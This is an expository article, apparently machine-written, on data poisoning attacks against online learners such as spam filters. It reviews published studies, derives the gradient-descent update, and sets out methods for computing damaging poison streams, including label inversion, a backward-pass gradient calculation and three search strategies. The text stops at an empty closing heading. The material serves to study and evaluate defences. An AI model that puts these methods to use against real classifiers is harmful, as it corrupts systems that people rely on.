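# Data poisoning attacks on online gradient descent and streaming classifiers

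## Learning one example at a time, and what a poisoner can change

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the examples a machine-learning model learns from. Most research on it concerns models trained on a fixed dataset. An online learner instead receives a stream of labelled examples and adjusts its model after each one, often while the model is already in use. Anyone who can alter or add some of those examples can steer the model.

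*Online Discriminative Spam Filter Training* (Goodman and Yih, 2006) describes a simple spam filter suited to the rules of a 2005 competition, in which filters received the correct label after every message. The filter keeps a weight for each word. To judge a message, it adds up the weights of the words that occur in it and converts the sum into a probability of spam. When the label arrives, it raises the weights of those words if the message was spam and lowers them if it was legitimate. All weights start at zero, so the first message gets a probability of one half, and if it is spam, each of its words gains 0.01. On one test collection, the filter missed 1.72% of spam at a threshold that misfiled 0.1% of legitimate mail, compared with 1.78% for the closest competition entry.

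The labels for such a filter come from users, some of whom are spammers. In *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview that draws on Google's defences, Bursztein (2018) reported that advanced spammer groups regularly marked masses of spam as "not spam" to throw Gmail's filter off, with at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein also advised comparing each newly trained classifier with the previous one, which suggests retraining in rounds. These attacks are therefore better evidence that spammers have the motive and access to poison a filter than of how poisoning affects a learner that updates on every message.

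### The update rule

Goodman and Yih's filter is a linear classifier that learns by online gradient descent. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) studied attacks on a slightly more general version in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*. Each example has a list x of d numbers, called features, and a label y that is +1 or −1. The model is a list w of d weights, one for each feature. Its score for an example is w·x, the sum of each feature times its weight. The predicted label is the sign of the score.

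The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y w·x)), measures how badly the model does on one example. It is close to zero when the score is large and has the right sign, and it grows roughly in proportion to the score when the sign is wrong. The L2 regulariser, (λ/2)‖w‖², is a penalty on large weights, and the constant λ sets its strength. On each example the learner takes one small step against the gradient of the two together, with step size ηₜ at position t:

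wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜ (∇ℓ(wₜ; xₜ, yₜ) + λwₜ)

For the logistic loss this works out as

wₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηₜλ) wₜ + ηₜ yₜxₜ / (1 + exp(yₜ wₜ·xₜ))

The first term shrinks every weight by the same proportion. The second adds a multiple of the example, and the multiple is larger the more wrong the model was. With λ = 0 and a step size of 0.02, the formula gives Goodman and Yih's filter, except that they write the labels as 1 and 0.

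Suppose a filter uses only two words, "prize" with weight 0.5 and "meeting" with weight −0.3, and let λ = 0.4 and the step size be 0.1. A spam message with both words arrives, so x = (1, 1) and y = +1. Its score is 0.2, barely on the spam side. Since 1/(1 + e^0.2) is 0.450, the weight of "prize" becomes 0.96 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.450 = 0.525 and the weight of "meeting" becomes 0.96 × (−0.3) + 0.045 = −0.243. The same message would now score 0.282.

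If an attacker flips the label to −1, the fraction becomes 0.550 and the learner subtracts instead of adding. The weights end at 0.425 and −0.343, and the message scores 0.082. A second flipped copy lowers the score to −0.025, so the learner classifies the message as legitimate.

The step size affects how far each example moves the model, and a schedule sets the step size at each position in the stream. Wang and Chaudhuri tested constant, slow-decay and fast-decay schedules. They tuned the starting step size η₀ so that the learner kept more than 90% test accuracy on a clean stream. The table gives the resulting step sizes for distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s in the MNIST collection, with λ = 0.4 and a stream of 400 examples. Positions are counted from 1.

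| Schedule | Step size at position t | η₀ | t = 1 | t = 100 | t = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | η₀ | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Slow decay | η₀/√t | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Fast decay | η₀/(λt) | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0.000625 |

Under fast decay, the first example gets a step 400 times as large as the last, compared with 20 times under slow decay. Later examples also wear away the effect of earlier ones, so whether early poison does the most damage depends on whether its larger steps outweigh this loss. Under fast decay, λ appears in both the penalty and the step size and cancels, so the shrinkage at position t is 1 − η₀/t.

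### What the attacker may touch

Attackers in this literature usually have a budget of at most K poison points. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as controlling a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples, and work on online learners has studied both methods. Wang and Chaudhuri let the attacker alter at most K examples in a stream of fixed length. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) lets the attacker insert up to K examples at any position.

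The same budget has somewhat different effects depending on whether the attacker alters examples or inserts them. Altering 40 examples in a stream of 400 poisons 10% of the stream and destroys 40 clean examples. Inserting 40 lengthens the stream to 440, so 9.1% of it is poisoned, and every clean example still reaches the learner. Clean examples that follow an insertion arrive later, though, so they get a smaller step if the step size decays over time.

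Some papers limit or penalize the size of the attacker's changes, either as well as limiting their number or instead of it. In *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019), the attacker may change every example as it arrives but is penalized for the size of each change. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026), which studies models that learn a sequence of tasks, limits both the number of tasks attacked and the average size of the perturbation in each.

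Limiting the size of each poisoned example matters because a few very large ones can ruin a classifier. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack on SpamBayes, a popular filter, assuming that its owner retrained it periodically, say every week. The attacker could write the body of a message but not its headers, and all attack mail entered training with the label "spam". Controlling 1% of the training messages, 101 in a set of 10,000, was enough to make the filter useless. The attack messages contained whole dictionaries, so 204 of them held more than six times as many words as the entire original training set.

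For a linear model under online gradient descent the problem is worse, because nothing in the update rule caps the size of a step. Go back to the two-word filter and let the attacker submit x = (1000, 1000) with label −1. The weights jump from 0.5 and −0.3 to about −99.5 and −100.3 in a single update. An attacker who wants to reverse the classifier can even aim, by choosing features along the line from the current weights to the desired ones and scaling them until the step covers the distance. (Pushing the model further in a direction it already favours is slower, since the gradient fades on examples that the model classifies confidently.)

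Researchers therefore assume a feasible set, the examples that the learner's filter lets through. Wang and Chaudhuri's set is a box in which every feature lies between −1 and 1, and their learner moves any example outside the box to the nearest point inside. The learner in Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri's study discards such examples. An attacker who knows the set can choose examples inside it, so neither rule weakens the attack. The choice of rule does affect unusual clean examples, which the learner either distorts or loses.

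An example inside the box can move each weight by at most ηₜ, but it can move all of them at once, by a total distance of up to ηₜ√d. A dictionary message, which has a 1 for every word, lies inside the box.

How much an attacker gains from controlling labels also depends on the feasible set. NIST lists a "label limit" for attackers who can supply examples but cannot choose their labels. Wang and Chaudhuri point out that (x, y) and (−x, −y) produce the same update, and their feasible set, a box, contains both x and −x, so an attacker with full control of the features gains nothing by also controlling the labels. In a real word filter, the features are ones and zeros, never minus ones, so a user who can press "not spam" can cause updates that someone who only writes messages cannot.

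### What the attacker knows

Researchers usually assume a white-box attacker, who knows the learner's model, update rule, settings and filters. Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker also knows every future example, in order. Zhang and colleagues call an attacker with this extra knowledge clairvoyant. The distinction matters because an outsider might learn the settings from a leaked configuration file, but can know future examples only if the stream has already been recorded.

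Researchers who assume a white-box attacker don't claim that such attackers are typical. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, an early attack on models with fixed training data, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) called it generally unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows the training set, but defended the assumption as a worst case. NIST gives the same reason for white-box analysis in general. Wang and Chaudhuri add that secrecy is a poor defence, because attackers can often reverse-engineer a model's parameters. Current work still makes the assumption. For example, *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* assumes an adversary who knows the current model and dataset. Other recent tests don't make it. *Online AutoML* (2026), which covers learners for networks of connected devices, used flipped labels and added noise, neither of which requires knowledge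 of the model.

Someone who tests their own learner already has white-box access to it. But a white-box attack shows the worst case only if the search for a damaging stream finds the most damaging one. The search methods are heuristics, so a failed attack may mean that the learner is robust or that the search got stuck.

### Why attacks on fixed datasets do not carry over

Offline attacks rest on a convenient fact about the trained model. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, give a current example. Their attacker adds a fixed number of points to a dataset and chooses the features of those points to maximise the loss on the clean data. On its face this is a nested problem, since every candidate set of points calls for retraining. But regularised logistic regression has exactly one best model, and it is the only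 point at which the gradient of the total loss is zero. Costa and colleagues can therefore replace "train the model" with one equation and hand the whole problem to an optimiser. (Their regulariser is λ‖w‖² without the half, so their λ counts double against Wang and Chaudhuri's.)

Biggio and colleagues had used the corresponding optimality conditions for support vector machines, another kind of classifier, to calculate how the trained model changes as an attack point moves. In their example runs on pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training images, one attack point raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%.

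An online learner's final weights are the result of its last update, and the gradient there is generally not zero, so the zero-gradient equation that offline attacks exploit does not hold. Changing one example also changes every later model, because the learner computes each later gradient at the shifted weights. To calculate a poison point's effect, the attacker has to trace it through every later update.

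The order of the examples also matters in online learning, whereas it has no effect when a model minimises a sum over all of them. Suppose a filter uses one word, whose weight starts at zero, with no regulariser and a step size of 1. It receives two messages containing the word, one labelled spam and the other legitimate. The offline minimiser is exactly zero because the two messages cancel. Online, if the spam message comes first, the weight rises to 0.5 and then falls by 0.622, to −0.122. In the other order it ends at +0.122, so the same data produce opposite classifiers, each favouring the label of the later message.

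*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) gives the general form of this effect by expanding a run of N gradient steps of constant size η around the starting weights. To first order, the weights change by −η times the sum of all the gradients, which is the same in any order. The second-order term depends on order because it is η² times a sum over pairs of examples, in which the curvature of the later example's loss multiplies the gradient of the earlier one. For the two messages this term is ∓0.125, close to the exact ∓0.122. If the step size decays, order affects even the first-order term, because each gradient is multiplied by its own step size.

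Shumailov and colleagues also showed that an attacker can do harm by changing only the order of the training examples. Rearranging an image classifier's training batches cut its test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%, and regrouping individual images across batches did far more damage. On a news-text task, rearranging whole batches made almost no difference. These networks made 50 to 200 passes over their data, and the attacker used the first pass to collect the data and controlled the order only after that. The results are therefore weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a linear model that sees each example once.

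Wang and Chaudhuri's experiments come closer to that case. The researchers computed poison points with Biggio and colleagues' offline method and put them at random positions in the stream. These points did less damage than the best attack designed for the online learner. They were both optimised for offline training and placed at random, and the comparison does not separate the effects of these two disadvantages.

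## Deciding whether the last model or every model counts

An online learner produces a new model after every example, so an attacker has to decide which models to damage. Wang and Chaudhuri distinguished two settings. Let f(w) be the attacker's gain from a model w, and let w_T be the model at the end of a stream of T examples. In the semi-online setting, the attacker changes the stream to maximise f(w_T). In the fully online setting, the attacker changes it to maximise f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(w_T), so every model counts equally.

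The gain f(w) can measure anything the attacker wants from a model w. Wang and Chaudhuri mention attackers who want a classifier to fail and attackers who want a recommender to favour their own products. In the experiments, f(w) is the classification error, the probability that w mislabels a fresh clean example.

The semi-online setting fits a model that is trained in one pass and then deployed. A bank might run a year of stored transactions through online gradient descent once, freeze the weights and install the resulting fraud detector. Nobody uses the intermediate models, so their errors don't matter. The fully online setting fits a model that makes predictions while it learns, such as Wang and Chaudhuri's example of a tool that predicts stock price changes. Bad predictions at noon lose money even if later updates correct the model before the market closes. Goodman and Yih's spam filter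 also fits this setting because it classifies each message before learning from it.

Some systems fall in between. If a learner updates all day but releases a copy to its users only at midnight, the sum should include only the midnight models.

The choice of objective can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Suppose a stream produces 400 models, each of which would misclassify 5% of clean examples if there were no attack. One attack raises the error to 50%, but only for the last 10 models. Another raises it to 50% for the first 200 models, after which it returns to 5%. The semi-online measure, which counts only the last model, favors the late attack, since the final error is 50% under that attack and 5% under the early one. But the early attack does more damage on average, with a mean error over all 400 models of 27.5%, compared with 6.1% for the late attack.

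### The same two names for different attackers

In Wang and Chaudhuri's paper, the two settings differ only in the goal. Both attackers are clairvoyant, and both may alter any K examples. If one setting turns out to be easier to attack, the goal must be the reason, at least if the search for poison points works equally well in both. (To save computation, the fully online attack summed over every tenth model rather than all of them.)

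Wang and colleagues kept the names "semi-online" and "fully online" but changed the attackers. Their semi-online attacker inserts examples instead of altering them and usually has the more specific goal of bringing the final model within a small distance of a chosen target model. The fully online attacker, which they added in a 2020 revision, sees only the data that has already arrived and inserts poison points at positions fixed in advance. In their experiments, they chose these positions at random, covering a tenth of the stream. They said they made the change because earlier fully online attacks either took too much computation on long streams with many features or required knowledge of the entire clean stream.

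| Version | Goal | Knowledge of the stream | Positions | Alter or insert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, semi-online | Maximise f(w_T) | All of it, in order | Any K | Alter |
| 2018, fully online | Maximise the sum of f(wₜ) | All of it, in order | Any K | Alter |
| 2019, semi-online | Bring the last model close to a target model | All of it, in order | Any, up to K | Insert |
| 2020 revision, fully online | Cause errors on clean examples as they arrive | Past only | Fixed in advance | Insert |

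Under the later definitions, comparing the settings no longer isolates the effect of the attacker's goal. If fully online attacks do less harm than semi-online ones, the cause could equally be the missing knowledge or the fixed positions.

The definition also shifts within the revised paper. Its two lemmas on the fully online setting let the attacker insert points at any position, while its experiments use a weaker attacker. The lemmas show that an attack that succeeds in the semi-online setting need not succeed in the fully online one. One lemma limits the damage on an easy task, and that limit also holds for the weaker attacker. The other shows that heavy damage is possible on a hard task, but this might not be true if the attacker couldn't choose the positions.

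Wang and Chaudhuri measured accuracy on separate test data, but for the fully online setting, Wang and colleagues used the online error rate, which is the share of clean examples that the learner misclassified on arrival. If the clean examples are drawn independently and the attacker cannot see ahead, this rate closely matches the average error of the models, because each model is tested on an example that did not influence it. The two can differ with a clairvoyant attacker, who knows the next clean example and can manipulate the current model to misclassify it.

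Later papers disagree about what kind of attack Wang and Chaudhuri's 2018 attack was. Zhang and colleagues accurately call it clairvoyant. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a greedy attack that lowers accuracy at each update. One of Wang and Chaudhuri's three search methods is greedy about which example to alter next, but it ranks the candidates by their effect on the final model or on the whole series of models. The baseline that Pang and colleagues attribute to the 2018 paper poisons a single batch for immediate effect, so beating it shows little about how a method compares with an attack planned over the whole stream. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) groups the 2018 attacker with those who watch the learner and react. An attacker who has the entire stream and the update rule doesn't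 need to react, because they can compute every future model exactly by simulating the learner.

### Whether an attacker may know the future

Zhang and colleagues object that attackers of live systems cannot know what data will arrive. Their attacker can change an example only as it arrives and cannot go back to earlier ones. Wang and Chaudhuri's clairvoyant attacker can in effect go back, because it can choose the poison at position 5 based on the clean example at position 300. Zhang and colleagues' 2019 preprint called their setting "perhaps more realistic" than the clairvoyant one, and the published version removed the word "perhaps".

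Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, add that an attacker who knows the whole stream effectively faces an offline optimisation problem, because they can work out every change before the learner starts. But the attacker still cannot use the zero-gradient shortcut of offline attacks.

Wang and Chaudhuri's argument against relying on secrecy is an instance of Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that defenders should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply the principle in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences against manipulated inputs, but they allow a defender to keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Future examples are at least as safe as such a secret, because querying a learner cannot reveal data that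 do not exist yet. Kerckhoffs' principle therefore supports assuming that the attacker knows the update rule, the settings and the filters, but not that the attacker knows future examples.

A clairvoyant attacker, who knows the future, provides a worst case. This attacker can always ignore that knowledge, so with the same permitted changes and a perfect search, it never does worse than an attacker who sees only the past. Any defence that withstands the clairvoyant attacker will therefore withstand the more limited one. Margiotta and colleagues call the clairvoyant attack "not realistically plausible" but use it as an upper bound on what attackers can achieve, and Zhang and colleagues keep it as a baseline for the same purpose. Carlini and colleagues argue for studying worst cases because random testing can miss rare failures. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials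 have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, whereas a deliberate search may find it.

Lessard, who co-wrote the objection, has since made a similar reply with Bose and colleagues, in work that computes guaranteed limits on the damage from poisoning. They concede that their attacker, who observes every model so far, "may seem unrealistic", but they do not restrict what the attacker knows because they want a bound on the worst case. However, each incoming example has a fixed probability of being poison, the clean examples are random draws, and the attacker reacts only to what has already happened. The guarantee therefore does not cover Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker, who chooses which positions in the stream to poison and knows what comes next.

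A defence that withstands a clairvoyant attack should also withstand attackers who can't see future data, but one that fails may still work against them. A tester who rejects a defence because it failed may therefore be discarding a useful one. How often this happens depends on how much seeing future data helps the attacker. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, attackers who planned ahead without seeing future data did nearly as well as the clairvoyant one on most datasets.

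The strength of the objection also depends on the deployment. Foresight is quite plausible for the bank's one-pass training run, because anyone who can edit the stored file can also read all of it, and so knows the whole stream if training follows the file's order. An attacker who adds all the poison after the last clean example, as Wang and colleagues did in their semi-online experiments, does not need foresight, only the current model and the date on which training stops. For the price predictor, assuming foresight makes sense only as a bound, because someone who knew tomorrow's prices would have little reason to poison the predictor.

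*Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) studies models that learn a sequence of tasks. Its attacker has the data of one task and no access to earlier tasks, later tasks or the trained model, but may poison all of that task's data. This defeats defences that assume only a small fraction of the training data is bad. Because an attacker can know little and still change a lot, a single label such as "realistic" is not enough to describe a test.

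### What to write down before measuring

If one test measures the damage from 10% poison under the 2018 fully online definition and another measures it under the 2020 one, the two results alone can't show which attack method is stronger or which learner is safer. The attackers differ in foresight, in their choice of positions and in whether they destroy clean examples. The learners start from different weights, and the tests score damage differently.

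NIST classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and Carlini and colleagues ask for the same three things in any description of an attacker. They note that without such a description, a claim that a defence works may be impossible to refute. For an online learner, each of the three involves more specific choices.

The tester should first state which models count and how much weight each one gets, since there are options besides the last model and the plain sum. Zhang and colleagues multiply the attacker's cost at each step by 0.99 for every step that has passed, so the first 100 models in their 300-step runs get two-thirds of the weight. Pang and colleagues measure the drop in accuracy from a single update, because they expect a monitor to halt training once accuracy visibly declines. If a report says only that an attack failed, readers may assume the result covers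 models the tester never scored.

The online error rate also depends on which examples are counted. Wang and colleagues exclude the poison points, which is sensible because counting them can inflate the rate. If a stream has 900 clean examples and 100 poison points, and a learner gets 45 of the clean examples wrong, its error rate on clean data is 5%. If the learner also disagrees with the label of every poison point and the tester counts those as mistakes, the rate becomes 14.5%, although users saw no additional errors.

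Evaluators should record the starting model and the result of a clean run from the same start. Wang and Chaudhuri's learner began with a classifier trained on held-out data, while Wang and colleagues' learner began with all weights at zero. An untrained learner makes mistakes early on even without an attack, and without a clean run for comparison, evaluators will wrongly attribute those mistakes to the attack.

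For the attacker's knowledge, "white-box" is too vague. The tester should say separately whether the attacker knows the update rule and settings, the filter, the current weights, the past examples and the future ones. Otherwise a comparison of two attacks may credit a search method with gains that came from foresight. The same list determines what counts as breaking a defence. Carlini and colleagues insist that an attack stay within the limits the defence was designed for, so a clairvoyant attack does not refute a defence that promises protection only against people who see the past. (It may still be worth reporting.)

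An attack that chooses where in the stream its poison points go may do more damage than one that uses random positions, even if its points are no better. To compare the points themselves, a tester has to give both attacks the same positions.

The budget causes the most confusion, because a percentage means little without its denominator. Wang and colleagues use 10% in two senses. In their lemmas, it is 10% of the number of clean points, so the attacker may add 100 poison points for every 1,000 clean ones. In their experiments, it is 10% of the whole stream, or 100 poison points for every 900 clean ones. The difference is more extreme in Pang and colleagues' work, where the attacker may poison every example in every batch for two passes through the training data. Because 40 clean passes come first, the poison is only 4.76% of what the model has received. A reader could easily take "100%" and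 "4.76%" for different attacks.

The tester should also say whether the attacker's budget grows with the stream. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* distinguishes attackers who poison a fixed number of tasks from those who poison a number proportional to the total. The distinction also applies to single examples. Forty poison points are 10% of a stream of 400 but 0.1% of a stream of 40,000, so a learner that withstands 40 points in a long test may still be vulnerable to an attacker who keeps supplying one example in ten.

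## Computing the most damaging stream

To create the most damaging stream, a clairvoyant attacker must choose which K examples to alter and what to replace them with. Wang and Chaudhuri use gradient ascent. They replace the attacker's goal with a smooth function, calculate how a small change in each example affects that function, and move selected examples in the direction that helps the attacker. They number the examples from 0 to T − 1, so wₜ is the model just before example t arrives and w_T is the final model.

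### Replacing the error count with a smooth goal

The attacker in the 2018 experiments wants to maximise classification error. The attacker cannot compute this error exactly, because it is an average over every example that might arrive, so Wang and Chaudhuri provide 200 clean validation examples for estimating it. The estimate is still awkward to optimise directly because it is a count of mistakes. A tiny change in the weights usually changes no prediction, so the gradient of the estimate is zero almost everywhere.

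The usual remedy is to replace the count of mistakes with the logistic loss, which rises smoothly as predictions get worse. But an attacker who maximises the loss does not necessarily maximise the number of mistakes. Let m = y w·x, which is positive when the model classifies an example correctly. The derivative of the loss log(1 + e^(−m)) with respect to m is −1/(1 + e^m), which is close to −1 for examples the model gets badly wrong and close to 0 for those it confidently gets right. Gradient ascent therefore mostly makes wrong predictions more wrong, which does not increase the number of mistakes.

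As a result, the search can stall at a constant classifier, which gives every example the same label. It is badly wrong on one class and confidently right on the other, and the class it gets right contributes almost nothing to the gradient.

For example, suppose the validation set has two examples, (1, 0.5) with label +1 and (1, −0.5) with label −1, and the attacker can move the weights no further than 10 from zero. The weights (0, −10) misclassify both examples, with a total loss of 10.0. The weights (8.9, −4.5) give both examples the label +1, so they misclassify only the second, but their total loss is 11.2. An attacker who maximises the loss will therefore prefer them to (0, −10).

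Wang and Chaudhuri solve this by flipping every label in the validation set and minimising the loss on the flipped set, which they call label inversion. In terms of the original labels, the attacker maximises the sum of −log(1 + e^m), which changes with m at a rate of −1/(1 + e^(−m)). This rate is close to −1 for examples the model still gets right and shrinks towards 0 for those it gets wrong, so the search concentrates on the remaining correct predictions. In the example above, the loss on the flipped labels is about 0.01 for (0, −10) and 6.7 for (8.9, −4.5), so the attacker now prefers the model that gets both examples wrong.

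The inverted goal is also concave in the weights, so any local maximum is global. It is not concave in the poison points, so the search for those can still get stuck at a lesser local maximum. None of the 2018 comparisons omits label inversion, so its contribution is unclear. Label inversion suits only attackers who want general failure on a two-class task. With more classes, there is no single opposite label, so the attacker has to choose a wrong label for each example.

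### One backward pass for every position

To trace a change in example t through to the final model, the attacker needs two derivatives of the update rule. Let pₜ = 1/(1 + exp(yₜ wₜ·xₜ)), the fraction that appears in the update for the logistic loss, and let I be the identity matrix. Then

∂wₜ₊₁/∂wₜ = (1 − ηₜλ) I − ηₜ pₜ(1 − pₜ) xₜxₜᵀ

∂wₜ₊₁/∂xₜ = ηₜyₜpₜ I − ηₜ pₜ(1 − pₜ) xₜwₜᵀ

The first derivative shows how much of an earlier change to the model remains after one update. The regulariser shrinks the change in every direction, and the arriving example shrinks it further along its own direction. The second shows how the arriving example's features affect the updated model.

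By the chain rule, the effect of example t on the final model is the second derivative at position t multiplied by the first derivative at every later position. Computing these products separately for each example in a stream of 400 would take 79,800 matrix multiplications. But the products for neighbouring positions share almost all their factors, so Wang and Chaudhuri compute them all in a single pass from the end of the stream to the beginning.

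Let F be the smooth goal and gₜ its gradient with respect to the model wₜ, taking into account everything that happens afterwards. The attacker runs the learner on the current stream, stores every model and calculates g_T from the validation examples. Then, for each position from T − 1 down to 0, the attacker calculates

∂F/∂xₜ = ηₜyₜpₜ gₜ₊₁ − ηₜ pₜ(1 − pₜ)(xₜ·gₜ₊₁) wₜ

gₜ = (1 − ηₜλ) gₜ₊₁ − ηₜ pₜ(1 − pₜ)(xₜ·gₜ₊₁) xₜ

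The first line gives the gradient for the example at that position, and the second carries the calculation one step back. In the fully online setting, the attacker also adds the gradient of F at wₜ whenever wₜ counts toward the attacker's objective, so a single pass is still enough.

Wang and Chaudhuri give the running time of the pass as O(Td²), because each of the T steps multiplies a vector by a d × d matrix. For the logistic loss, the attacker can reduce this to O(Td) by using the two lines above, which involve only products of vectors. With 400 examples and 50 features, that is on the order of 20,000 operations instead of a million.

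In their equation 11, Wang and Chaudhuri write the first derivative with the factor 1 − 2ληₜ. The factor should be 1 − ληₜ, because their stated regulariser, (λ/2)‖w‖², has gradient λw. Their version would be correct for λ‖w‖², the regulariser that Costa and colleagues use. It is unclear whether the code for the experiments has the same error.

If it does, the search underestimated the influence of early examples. With λ = 0.4 and a constant step size of 0.005, the regulariser alone shrinks the effect of the first example to 45% by the end of a 400-example stream. With the extra factor of 2, the calculated figure would be 20%. This could bias the search towards positions too late in the stream, though the measured accuracies would still be those of real attacks. One can catch such errors by changing one feature of one example by 0.0001, rerunning the learner and comparing the change in F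 with the gradient.

*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) applies the same backward calculation to models with billions of parameters, where storing the model after every update would take too much space. Its algorithm keeps only a few of the intermediate models and recreates the others by rerunning parts of the training. Storage then grows with the logarithm of the number of updates, but the calculation requires several extra training runs. This is unnecessary for a linear model, since 400 models with 50 weights each take only 20,000 numbers to store.

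Wang and Chaudhuri optimise only the features of a poison point and leave its label fixed. This does not weaken their attacker, since negating the features has the same effect as flipping the label when the feasible set is symmetric. The two would not be equivalent for a learner with a bias term, a number that the learner adds to every score and updates along with the weights. A bias acts like the weight of a feature that always equals 1, and the attacker cannot change that 1 to −1.

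The feasible set may also be asymmetric, as it is for a word filter whose features lie between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues prove that if the classifier has no bias term, an attacker can still give every poison point the label +1, as long as the search covers both the permitted positive examples and the negated versions of the permitted negative ones. For the word filter, these form two boxes that touch only at the point where every feature is zero. Gradient ascent that starts in one box may never reach the other, so a tester should start searches in both. Engstrom and colleagues instead optimise the labels too, treating each one as a set of probabilities.

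### Moving a poison point

A gradient describes the effect of small changes, but a damaging poison point may be far from the example it replaces. Suppose a learner has a single weight w = 1, a step size of 0.5 and no regulariser, and an attacker wants to lower the weight as much as possible. The next clean example is (1, +1), which would raise the weight to 1.134. The attacker considers changing this example to (−1, +1).

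At the clean example, the weight changes by 0.5 × (0.269 − 0.197) = 0.036 for each unit of change in the feature. Lowering the feature by 2 should therefore lower the weight by about 0.07. The weight actually ends at 0.634 instead of 1.134, a drop of 0.50, which is about seven times the estimate.

The estimate is poor because two effects nearly cancel at the clean example. Reducing the feature makes the weight increase less, but it also lowers the probability the model assigns to the label, which makes the update larger. Once the feature is negative, both effects lower the weight. The slope rises from 0.036 at the clean example to 0.25 when the feature is zero and 0.46 when it is −1.

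The attacker therefore has to move each poison point in small steps and recalculate the gradient along the way. Wang and Chaudhuri update a point by

x ← proj(x + ε ∂F/∂x)

where proj moves the result to the nearest point in the feasible set. The multiplier ε starts at √d/100, or about 0.07 for 50 features, and shrinks as the search goes on. Each step changes every later model too, so the attacker must rerun the learner before calculating the next set of gradients.

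Small steps do not always help. If the weight in the example is 2 instead of 1, the slope at the clean example is −0.045. A small step would lower the weight only by raising the feature above 1, outside the allowed box, so the search stops where it started. Yet changing the feature to −1 would again lower the weight by 0.50.

In one dimension, this happens whenever the clean example's score is above about 1.28. With many features, the search can usually try other directions, but a learner that starts from a trained classifier, as in the 2018 tests, may be confident about many of the clean examples. An easy precaution is to run a second search from the flipped label.

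### Choosing which positions to poison

The attacker must also choose which examples to alter. There are about 2 × 10⁵⁵ ways to choose 40 positions in a stream of 400, so trying them all is impossible. Wang and Chaudhuri propose three shortcuts.

**The Incremental attack** greedily chooses which positions in the stream to alter. It calculates the gradient for every example and moves the example with the largest gradient by one small step. Then it recalculates the gradients and selects again, possibly choosing the same example. It stops when it has altered K different examples or reached a limit on the number of steps.

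This search can use any set of positions, but it is slow because each full pass through the stream changes only one example. The example with the largest gradient is also not always the one where a change does the most damage. For the earlier learner with w = 1 and a step size of 0.5, the example (0, +1) has a gradient of 0.25, about seven times that of (1, +1), so the Incremental attack would select it first. But changing its feature to −1 lowers the resulting weight by only 0.37, compared with 0.50 for (1, +1).

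The stopping rule is also a weakness. If the search stops as soon as it has altered K examples, the last of them has moved by only one small step. The printed pseudocode, however, continues while the number of altered examples is at most K, so it can end with K + 1 of them. A tester can avoid both problems by altering no new examples after the first K and continuing to improve those. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) describes a similar procedure for fixed datasets, which makes several passes over the poison points, optimising one at a time while the rest stay unchanged.

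**The Interval attack** alters K consecutive examples. It places a window at the start of the stream and optimises all K examples in the window together. It then restores the clean stream, moves the window along and repeats the process. It keeps the window that gave the best value of F.

Optimising the examples together makes each pass more productive, but the attack cannot divide its budget between different parts of the stream. If later clean examples undo the damage, most of the models in a fully online test may be unaffected. The range of windows also has a small error. The last window starts at T − K − 1, so no window includes the stream's final example. If the attacker moves the window by several positions at a time to save computation, the search may miss several more examples. A tester should add the window that starts at T − K.

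**The Teach-and-Reinforce attack** spends a share α of the budget on the first examples in the stream, to teach the learner a bad model. It spreads the rest evenly over the remaining stream to keep the model bad. With 400 examples, a budget of 40 and α = 0.5, the attack alters the first 20 examples and then every 19th. It optimises all the altered examples together, repeats this for α = 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and keeps the best result.

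This search needs the least computation because it tests only four sets of positions. It cannot put the whole budget at the end of the stream, so it is a poor choice if only the last model matters and late poison is most effective. It can also leave part of its budget unused because it rounds the spacing up to a whole number. For example, with a budget of 160 and α = 0, it alters every third example, or 134 in total.

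The table compares the computation required for a stream of 400 points and a budget of 40, assuming for illustration that each poison point needs 50 steps. One pass means running the learner forward and calculating the gradients backward.

| Search | Positions it can use | Passes | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental | Any | 2,000 | Follows large gradients into a local optimum |
| Interval, trying every window | One block of 40 | 18,000 | Leaves distant models unharmed |
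| Interval, trying every tenth window | One block of 40 | 1,800 | Also misses the best place for the block |
| Teach-and-Reinforce | The start plus an even spread | 200 | Cannot concentrate on the end |

Wang and Chaudhuri describe the Interval attack as faster than the Incremental one. With these figures, it is faster only if the window moves by more than nine positions at a time. In either attack, the attacker can save some computation by starting each forward run at the beginning of the window, since poison cannot affect earlier models.

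### What the 2018 tests found

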